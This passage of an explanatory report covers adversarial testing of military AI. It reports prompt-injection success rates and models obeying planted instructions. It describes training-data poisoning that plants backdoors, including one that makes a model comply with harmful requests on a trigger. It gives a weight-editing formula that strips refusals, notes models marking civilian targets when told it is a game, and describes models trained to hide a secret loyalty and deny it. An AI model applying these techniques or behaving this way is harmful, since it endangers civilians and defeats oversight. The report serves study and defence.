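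The most detailed comparison, in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and armed forces can run on their own closed networks. Reflection tested one fixed attack, a planted message written to look as if it came from the user. It ran the attack 949 times per model and setting on one set of tasks, with and without a short policy that the agent should ignore instructions in the material it reads.

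| Model | Attack success without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

The choice of model clearly matters, and a policy of a few lines stops most of these attacks. But the policy is an added instruction like those in the twelve-defence study, and those defences had also passed tests that used this kind of fixed attack. Reflection itself warns that the results do not show robustness to attackers who adapt.

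It also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated red-teaming agent that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts at prompt injection seldom worked, but the agent could still find at least one working attack in most scenarios, because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over 200 attempts. Buyers therefore need the success rates both per attempt and over many attempts, but they don't always get both. When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in early 2026, only one had published how success rises with the number of attempts.

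Even a well-designed test can miss an attack that nobody thought to include. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that had withstood every attack in a commissioned test. A researcher then designed an attack for that agent and succeeded more than half the time in a small sample. He arranged a set of files so that the agent's reasonable next step would run his code, without giving it any harmful instruction.

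### Limiting tools and permissions

None of the twelve defences took tools or permissions away from the agent. Because the same attacks work on models from many developers, Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from determining its actions.

For the summariser, developers could split the work between two models. The first reads the incoming reports. A sentence planted in a report may still manipulate the first model's output, but that model has no access to secret files or outgoing mail. The second can search the databases, but it receives only fixed fields from the first, such as a place, a date and a type of vehicle. Ordinary software checks each field and restricts outgoing messages to approved addresses.

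Adaptive attackers gain much less from clever wording against such limits, because persuasion has no effect on a list of approved addresses. Testers can also check the list far more thoroughly than they can check a language model, though they still have to look for ordinary software flaws and overly broad permissions. The limits also make the agent somewhat less useful to the headquarters, because the second model can no longer follow up an odd detail in the original text.

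Permissions also do not protect the summary, because the model needs no tool to leave out a paragraph about troops at a bridge. The headquarters can reduce that risk by having software check that the summary refers to all forty reports and by having analysts read a sample of the originals. Further training and filters are still worth adding, since they stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder. But the evidence does not support relying on either alone where a single successful attack could expose secret files.

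### Backdoors from 250 documents

An enemy can also prepare an attack before the armed forces have chosen a model. Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, some of which anyone can write or edit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends on the number of documents the attacker controls rather than their share of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the text, which would become impractical as training collections grew.

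Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

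A contract that limits unverified text to a small percentage would therefore give little protection. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. A limit of 0.1 per cent would allow about 155,000 such documents.

The team found the same pattern when it poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made the model comply whenever the trigger was present. Adding a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. This is probably the more relevant result for a defence contractor who adapts a public model with a few thousand examples of staff work, because anyone who supplies those examples could include poisoned ones.

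The experiments are far from demonstrating a working attack on a headquarters. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows whether a subtler one, such as omitting a particular unit from summaries, would need more poisoned documents. Today's leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives realistic safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. While these questions remain open, armed forces have good reason to record the sources of their own training examples and to keep an agent's permissions narrow so that a triggered backdoor can do less.

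### Commercial models asked to find targets

The exercises described so far count it as a failure when a model obeys an attacker. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, instead tested whether commercial models would obey a user who wanted help selecting targets. The company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

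In one task, the models marked targets in drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, medics and ambulances. Most of the images were generated. In another task, the models reported whether an observer drone could see people. Strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then received pictures of the casualties, but most continued the task. The last task used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. Many models marked the school, which an American strike had hit in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians.

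Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so when told that it was for a game. Wilkins (2026) reports in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* that GPT-6 Astra selected at least one target 6 per cent of the time normally and 92 per cent of the time when told that it was for a video game. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate rose from 36 to 82 per cent. No separate filter blocked any request.

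The study tests the safeguards that keep civilian customers from misusing commercial models. It does not cover models configured for military use, and Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or real American military workflows. A high response rate would not be a fault in a model that an army lawfully uses to mark tanks, but marking an ambulance or a surrendering soldier would be a grave error. To measure how often the model makes that error, military testers would have to run the exercise on their own configured system, with images in which they know what every object is.

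The video-game result is still a concern, because an unverified remark about the situation changed what the models did. An enemy might plant a report containing a similar remark, such as a claim that the troop movements it describes are part of an exercise. Red teams could easily test whether the summariser then plays down those movements.

### When refusing is also a failure

Soldiers have a lawful reason to ask how insurgents hide roadside bombs, but many commercial models treat such questions as dangerous. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has demanded that suppliers let it use their models for all "lawful purposes". By that standard, a refusal during an operation is a failure.

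In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models refuse military questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military language models and so has an interest in the results. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they expected models to refuse, and the team put them to 31 public models and three military ones. The public models answered between 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano) and 66.7 per cent (DeepSeek R1) of the questions. Because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused, these rates don't show how often soldiers meet refusals in everyday work. They also don't measure whether the answers were right.

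The team then removed most refusals from one of its own models by editing the weights. It compared the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference as a direction, r, scaled to length 1. It then changed the relevant weight matrices W according to

W' = W − r·rᵀ·W

The subtracted term is the part of each matrix's output that points along r, so a full edit stops these matrices from adding to the signal associated with refusing. In practice, a search program chose the strength of the edit in each layer. The share of questions answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, while performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. The edit also shows that a model's refusals offer little protection once an enemy has stolen its weights.

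A model that refuses many requests can still be manipulated. GPT-OSS-120B refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions, yet in Reflection's test it carried out 32.5 per cent of the planted instructions. To resist prompt injection, a model has to recognise who an instruction came from. Refusals depend mainly on what is being asked for, so a model that readily refuses violent requests may still follow a harmless-looking instruction to leave one report out of a summary.

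The two aims conflict in some cases. If a planted instruction asks for something openly destructive, the model's refusal may be the last barrier, and a model edited never to refuse lacks it. Developers who want to stop manipulation also train models to distrust claims such as "I am authorised to see this", which honest officers make too. Reflection's figures for Beam show how hard it is to separate harmless requests from harmful ones. On ambiguous requests, Beam helped with 70.8 per cent of those that human reviewers considered harmless and declined or redirected 83.4 per cent of those they considered harmful. Many military questions are ambiguous in this way.

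Testers can show the conflict by running both lawful requests and attacks on every new version and reporting both results. A version that answers more of the veterans' questions but also follows more planted instructions is not clearly an improvement. Developers can ease the conflict by checking users' authority outside the conversation. The login system records who the user is and what that person may see, and ordinary software can allow or block access to files and tools accordingly. The model can then answer an authorised officer frankly without relying on a user's claim to be one.

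## What wartime use and government audits show

Wartime use should provide the best evidence of how military models fail, because the attackers are real, unlike those in competitions and field exercises. But the public record of it consists mostly of satellite photographs, remarks by officials and a few accuracy figures. Government audits are better documented, but they examine whether an armed force has the people, rules and habits to test its models properly, and auditors don't attack the models themselves.

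### Tyres, paint and decoy drones

A satellite image from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 700 kilometres from Ukraine. Some observers thought the tyres were a shield, while others thought they were meant to confuse weapons that recognise targets by appearance. A year later, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, many computer-vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", The Defense Post reported.

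The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Business Insider more cautiously presents it as a comment on what this kind of tactic can do. That reading is safer, because Moore described a weakness of many models but did not say it had caused any weapon to miss. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* reports that Russia also painted aircraft before covering them with tyres. If developers trained a model to recognise tyre-covered aircraft, Russia could replace the tyres with something else.

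Russia also repainted warships of its Black Sea Fleet around the time Ukraine began firing Storm Shadow cruise missiles. According to The War Zone, the dark paint, which also suppresses infrared radiation, was very likely meant to break up the ships' outlines and prevent the missile's software from matching them. A missile that compares its view with a stored picture may not use a trained model, so this case is better evidence about machine recognition in general than about modern AI.

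Other deceptions create false targets. Russian crews painted silhouettes of fighter jets on the concrete of their air bases, but helicopter pilots landed on some of them, according to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024), which shows an attack helicopter parked on a painted Su-30 in Crimea. An analyst who compares pictures from several days would recognize the decoy, but a detector that examines one picture at a time might still be fooled on a day when no helicopter is there.

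Russia has used decoys in the air on a much larger scale. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that Russia mixed decoy drones with armed ones. Russia launched at least 1,889 drones in October 2024, 80 per cent more than in August. Fewer than 6 per cent had hit a discernible target since the end of July. At that rate, October's launches would have produced up to about 113 hits. The decoys target air defences as a whole and would work in much the same way without AI.

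### Maven's accuracy

Better figures exist for Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the programme's main software platform. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects a target, compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

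In published tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Maven's training images came mainly from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings.

These errors arose without enemy interference, but an enemy could exploit them by moving vehicles where the model performs worst. The figures leave out false alarms and predate much of the system's present use. CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

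How much such errors matter depends on how analysts use the model. Suppose a set of images contains 100 vehicles. The model finds 60 of them, an analyst working alone would find 84, and their mistakes are independent. If both search every image, together they find about 94. If the analyst checks only what the model has flagged, they find about 50, because nobody looks for the 40 that the model missed.

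That second arrangement may still be an improvement. According to CSIS, drones in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars collected some footage that nobody ever watched. If analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, they find about eight of the 100 vehicles without the model. A fair test therefore has to compare the system with what the headquarters could do without it, as well as with a careful analyst who has unlimited time.

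In the best-known measure of Maven's benefits, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the exercises matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is strong evidence that the software saves labour, but it does not show how the 20 would cope if the enemy were feeding the system false targets.

### The scale of the Iran campaign

The United States used this way of working in a major war in 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven that puts the programme's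 pace at up to 5,000 targets in a day.

With this many targets, reviewers have little time to check each one. If 20 people were on duty around the clock, they would have 480 working hours a day, or about 29 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and less than six for 5,000. The actual number of reviewers is not public, and planners had probably studied many fixed sites long before the campaign began. But an analyst with six minutes is less likely to notice a decoy, a planted report or a building that has changed its use.

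The published figures are counts of targets and strikes. They don't show how many of those targets the system identified correctly, how often analysts rejected its suggestions, or whether Iran tried to deceive it. They do show that American commanders now rely on AI while working at great speed. This makes robustness more important, but the figures are not evidence that the system is robust.

### Why an attack is hard to tell from an ordinary error

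An adversarial failure is one caused by an enemy's interference with the model's inputs or training data. Maven's poor results outside deserts are ordinary errors by this definition. If a missile overlooked a bomber because the enemy had placed tyres on it, that would be an adversarial failure. The distinction matters for repairs because more varied training images may fix an ordinary error, whereas an enemy will look for a way around the fix.

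Outsiders can rarely apply the definition to a real event. For example, nobody can tell from the result of the American strike on the school in Minab whether a model marked the building, an analyst approved an outdated entry on a list, or the error arose somewhere else. Investigators would need the images, the model's version and output, and a record of who changed what afterwards.

| Case | What the public record shows | What is missing |
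|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Russia laid them out, and a US official said such coverings confuse many models | Hit rates for covered and uncovered aircraft |
| Repainted warships | The paint appeared as Ukraine began to use image-matching missiles | A missile's own images, or a miss that the paint caused |
| Painted fighter jets | Crews painted them and helicopters landed on them | Whether any model or analyst took them for aircraft |
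| Decoy drones | Russia mixed them with armed drones | Whether an AI model helped to sort them |
| Maven outside deserts | Its success rate fell without an attack | Results under deliberate deception |

Armed forces have reasons to withhold the missing evidence. A force that admits a decoy fooled it invites more decoys, and a force that reveals its own successful decoy helps the enemy train against it. Both sides may also lie. The deceptions that become public are a poor sample because a perfectly hidden aircraft never appears in a news report, whereas an obvious failure, such as a painted jet with a helicopter parked on it, does.

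Even complete hit rates might not show whether the tyres work. If missiles hit 15 of 20 uncovered bombers and 12 of 20 covered ones, the difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance. To detect a real difference of that size reliably, analysts would need about 150 aircraft in each group, more long-range bombers than Russia has. The aircraft would also have to be alike in everything except the tyres, but crews may well cover the ones they consider most exposed.

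Wartime reports are therefore most useful as ideas for tests. A red team can fly over a retired aircraft a few hundred times, with and without tyres on it, and measure how much the tyres affect a model's ability to recognise it, which a war correspondent cannot do. Whether anyone runs such tests depends on the testing organisation, and the American record on that subject is much more detailed.

### Cuts to the operational test office

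On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which had issued Manual 5000.101 on testing AI less than six months earlier. He directed the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to reduce its civilian staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee operational and live-fire testing. A 12 August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) repeats the audit's main numbers.

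| | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row was calculated by simple division and is only a rough guide to the workload, because the staffing figures include administrators and leave out military personnel. The list of programmes shrank for several reasons, not only staff cuts.

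From January to June 2026, GAO compared staffing data from before and after the order, interviewed officials, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that manages much of the Pentagon's test data. The remaining officers told GAO they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. When work on the institute's contract stopped, the officers lost access to test data for about two months. A shortage of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

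These officers also said the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They know the work best but have an interest in defending their office. The audit does not show that more faulty weapons have reached troops, though such a rise would be hard to detect because DOT&E would normally document it. The auditors also found some benefits, including simpler processes and a new technical director.

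The Pentagon can buy new technology through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route in February 2026. Congress had provided $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to expand that oversight. Some officers feared that the armed services might use the faster route to avoid certain tests. The audit does not address AI specifically, but an AI programme that took this route could reach troops without DOT&E ever reviewing it.

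The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money, more than $300 million a year according to Hegseth's order. Warren and her co-signatories say that, as of May 2026, the department had produced no analysis to justify them. Congress has partly responded through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. It requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work.

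### The end of public test reports

By 31 July 2026, DOT&E had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the removal became a public dispute in August, when Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. The law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version if the main report is restricted, so Congress may still receive unclassified reports that the public no longer sees.

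One argument for secrecy is that an enemy could use a list of a weapon's failures, but these reports were already unclassified. They let outsiders follow whether testing was getting better or worse. One gave the share of systems whose testing DOT&E judged fully adequate. Without next year's figure, nobody outside the government can tell whether the staff cuts reduced that share.

### What ten AI projects reported

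The GAO's October 2026 audit examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name since 2021 for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and the project descriptions were current to March 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these dates and most of the results.

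| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Has guidance established oversight bodies, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Has guidance taken steps towards oversight activities? | 7 yes |

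The three "don't know" answers are the most worrying for anyone who wants a continuous test cycle, because a team that doesn't know whether anybody will monitor its model can't know whether anybody will notice drift or an attack. The audit's director told Eisner that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain these answers. The six teams that had identified risks are not necessarily worse off than the four that had not, since a team that looks hard for risks will usually find some.

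The auditors hand-picked ten projects, which can't represent a department that counted 378 AI use cases and whose officials thought the true number was probably higher. The auditors acknowledge that the results do not generalise, and because the sample was not random, nobody can calculate a margin of error. The answers are also self-reported. An answer that a model will be monitored describes only an intention, and the survey did not measure how any of the ten models performed under attack.

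The findings about staff and organisation are firmer, because the auditors could check them against documents and officials' accounts. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI division, but the division had filled only three by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials considered further hiring unlikely during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work remained unfinished.

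Two answers point to obstacles for red teams. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises the audit, reports that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools in its classified environment. The Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Testers in that position have only black-box access to models their own side has bought, so they cannot test the white-box attacks available to a thief who steals the weights.

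The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. Another GAO audit of how agencies buy AI found that the Pentagon's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from their purchases. One office can therefore negotiate good testing terms with a supplier without other offices learning of them.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

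Models now arrive faster mainly because of Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026. It requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). It does not require every unit to switch within that time. The office must measure how fast it deploys models, but the strategy contains no comparable measure for attacks found or repaired.

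A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and security approvals. Much of the Pentagon's detailed guidance on testing AI, including Manual 5000.101, is departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive it. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

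Thirty days is short compared with the months of security testing ChatGPT underwent before the department added it to GenAI.mil. Some of that work need not be repeated for each version. Testers can replay stored attacks overnight, and a supplier can give them access before the public release. Two red-team campaigns with repairs in between are much harder to fit into thirty days, since the campaigns alone took four weeks in the imaginary drone detector's test cycle.

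### Eight suppliers on classified networks

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to provide their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Anthropic, which was not on the list, had refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

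Before the agreements, the Pentagon depended on one supplier for leading language models on its most secret networks, and the dispute showed how awkward that could be. With several suppliers, a headquarters can withdraw a compromised model and keep working, or use one model to check another's summary.

But each supplier adds more models to test. If only four of the eight provide their own models, and each releases a new one every three months, testers will have 16 models to evaluate a year, or about one every 23 days. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. Using different suppliers also doesn't guarantee different weaknesses, because attacks on one language model often work on others.

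### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a move toward more cautious governance.

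The text supports both readings. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also requires that models be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Several of its orders bear directly on adversarial testing:

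- Within 90 days, by 3 September, the Pentagon was to update its directive on autonomous weapons and review it every year after that.
- Within 120 days, by 3 October, the Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard test methods for AI in national security.
- By the same date, agencies were to draw up baseline security practices and form partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises.
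- A plan for more computing power should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Another clause, which could help testers more than any of these, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without it, a supplier could quietly replace the version that a red team had tested.

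Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for mandating deployment within a month, but that rule comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum. They also object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. This is only partly fair, because it assigns the test methods to named officials but spreads the wider duty across agencies. Their complaint about money is stronger, since the memorandum provides no funding of its own. White House officials also review the new test methods before any publication, so the public may never see them.

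### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that delay also leads to deaths. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said that obstacles in testing and contracting now count as operational risks instead of bureaucratic inconveniences.

Updating models quickly can also improve security. The strategy calls for the armed forces to release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Frequent updates can defeat an attack designed for an older version, and newer language models can be much harder to manipulate, as the competition results for two versions of Gemini showed. A headquarters that keeps an old model for a year while it carefully tests the replacement may be less safe than one that switches after a month.

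Critics reply that fielding models quickly without testing them is self-defeating. Kane and Chaudhry, who welcome the removal of many old barriers, argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. They also worry that officers will instead defer to a fluent answer with precise coordinates. They cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from April 2025, so the percentages describe older models than the ones the Pentagon is now buying. A more current sign of trouble is that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

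The claim about a race depends partly on what rivals do. According to the June memorandum, America's competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum cites no evidence for this, and a government's description of its rivals is a poor basis for judging how China tests its models. Wartime use elsewhere doesn't supply the missing evidence. Israel and Ukraine have both used AI to help select targets, but that shows only that they trusted the systems enough to use them. If Chinese testers are careful, an American force that skips tests to keep up could end up with less reliable models and still have no lead.

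The public evidence suggests that the 30-day target is less dangerous on its own than when combined with so few testers. A well-staffed organisation with automated regression tests, early access to new models and the right to refuse a bad one could probably handle most monthly updates and save long campaigns for large changes. The Pentagon has set a pace that requires such an organisation while cutting its independent test office, DOT&E, by three quarters. DOT&E does not test every chatbot on GenAI.mil, so the cuts do not affect all models equally, and they matter most for weapons, where errors do the most harm.

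### The Senate bill of October 2026

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report more. It was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October, but provisions of this kind often become law as part of the annual defence authorisation act.

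| Deadline | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| 180 days after it becomes law | The defense secretary issues the reporting rules |
| Every 90 days | Companies certify that their information is still accurate and complete |
| 72 hours after discovery | Companies report national security incidents, such as stolen model weights |
| 7 days after finding that a problem is material | Companies report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model |

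Companies would have to disclose who has access to their weights and training, any sabotage of their data or models, and any cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. The 72-hour rule could be especially valuable to testers. Once an enemy may have the weights, testers should stop assuming black-box access and repeat their tests with white-box attacks.

The seven-day limit is weaker than it looks because it starts only when the company determines that the problem is material. A company that took two months to decide would still be on time. The bill's security guidance for suppliers would also be voluntary. A company can report only the weaknesses it knows about, and finding the others would still take a red team with the access and time to attack the model as the Pentagon has configured it.

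## How the tests and red teams are themselves evaluated

A red team may report few weaknesses because the system is strong or because the team searched badly. The list of findings looks the same either way, so evaluators need to judge the red team separately from the system it attacked. DARPA weighs the damage a team does against the time and money it spends. Other evaluators plant faults in advance and count how many the team finds.

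### DARPA's score for a red team

In SABER's field exercises against a ground vehicle and a drone, DARPA will judge the red team by a single number, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 10, P is 0.5. T is the time the team needs to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost, both scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θP, θT and θC set how much each counts. A better attack has a smaller P, T and C, and so a higher score. DARPA expects the score to rise above the first experiment's baseline by 10 per cent in the third month of each exercise, 20 per cent in the sixth and 40 per cent in the ninth.

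The attacks below are invented. The last two columns show the score with equal weights of 1/3, and with weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost.

| Attack | P | T | C | Equal weights | More weight on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| More damage, slightly faster and cheaper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Same damage in half the time at half the cost | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
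| No attack at all | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, the second and third attacks both score 40 per cent above the baseline. The red team could therefore meet DARPA's final target without slowing the vehicle any further. The formula gives its highest score to a team that makes no attack at all.

A cheaper attack still helps an enemy, because more units can use it more often. In its call for proposals, DARPA describes the metric as a way to find a range of workable trade-offs instead of a single best attack. Giving performance more weight removes most of the problem, as the last column shows, but DARPA hasn't said what the weights will be. They may also differ between the two exercises, in which case nobody can compare the vehicle's score directly with the drone's.

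DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost only after the baseline experiments, and that choice matters as much as the weights. With a maximum cost of $1 million, saving $100,000 lowers C by 0.1, but with a maximum of $200,000, the same saving lowers C by 0.5. DARPA should fix the scale before the later experiments and report P, T and C separately. It says the score applies to the entire red team, so the score won't show which contractor's technique caused a change in it.

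ARTE also gives no indication of how many weaknesses the team overlooked. To measure that, somebody has to know the answers beforehand.

### Planted backdoors

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, created such a test for backdoors through its TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme. In each round, evaluators trained a large collection of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams practised on labelled examples and submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen.

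The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The most successful method, trigger inversion, works backwards from a suspicious output to find a pattern that would cause it. The best trigger-inversion detector had an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00 in 15 of 17 rounds, and 0.86 and 0.71 in the other two. On object-detection models, the type most like the imaginary drone's, it scored 0.96 and 0.93. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the programme ran more than 17 rounds and these are the ones in which teams applied it with some success.

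A high AUC is also less reassuring when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half the models tested have backdoors, nine alarms in ten are correct. But if an army checks 1,000 downloaded models and only ten have backdoors, the detector raises nine correct alarms and 99 false ones.

Different teams' detectors often raised false alarms about the same models. In most rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. The evaluators suspected that these models had learned shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, which behave much like planted triggers. An enemy could exploit such shortcuts too, so some false alarms may be worth investigating.

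Combining detectors from different teams improved the results. In one round with image classifiers, the combined detectors of three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best single team. Cross-entropy is a penalty that is highest for confident wrong answers, and answering "50 per cent" every time would give 0.69. Other ways of combining detectors worked well on one set of hidden models and poorly on the next, apparently because they had adapted too closely to the first set.

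The evaluators also tested whether the detectors could find weaker backdoors. In the main language-model round, every planted trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time, and four teams' detectors achieved perfect scores. On 12 additional models whose triggers worked less often, results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. With so few models, a few errors can change a score a lot. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers had lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 for most detectors. Weak backdoors are still worth testing, because an enemy who can paint a trigger symbol on every tank's turret would benefit even if the symbol hid only one tank in three.

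### Language models with hidden objectives

Auditors of language models look for any kind of unwanted behaviour, which is harder than deciding whether a model has a backdoor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

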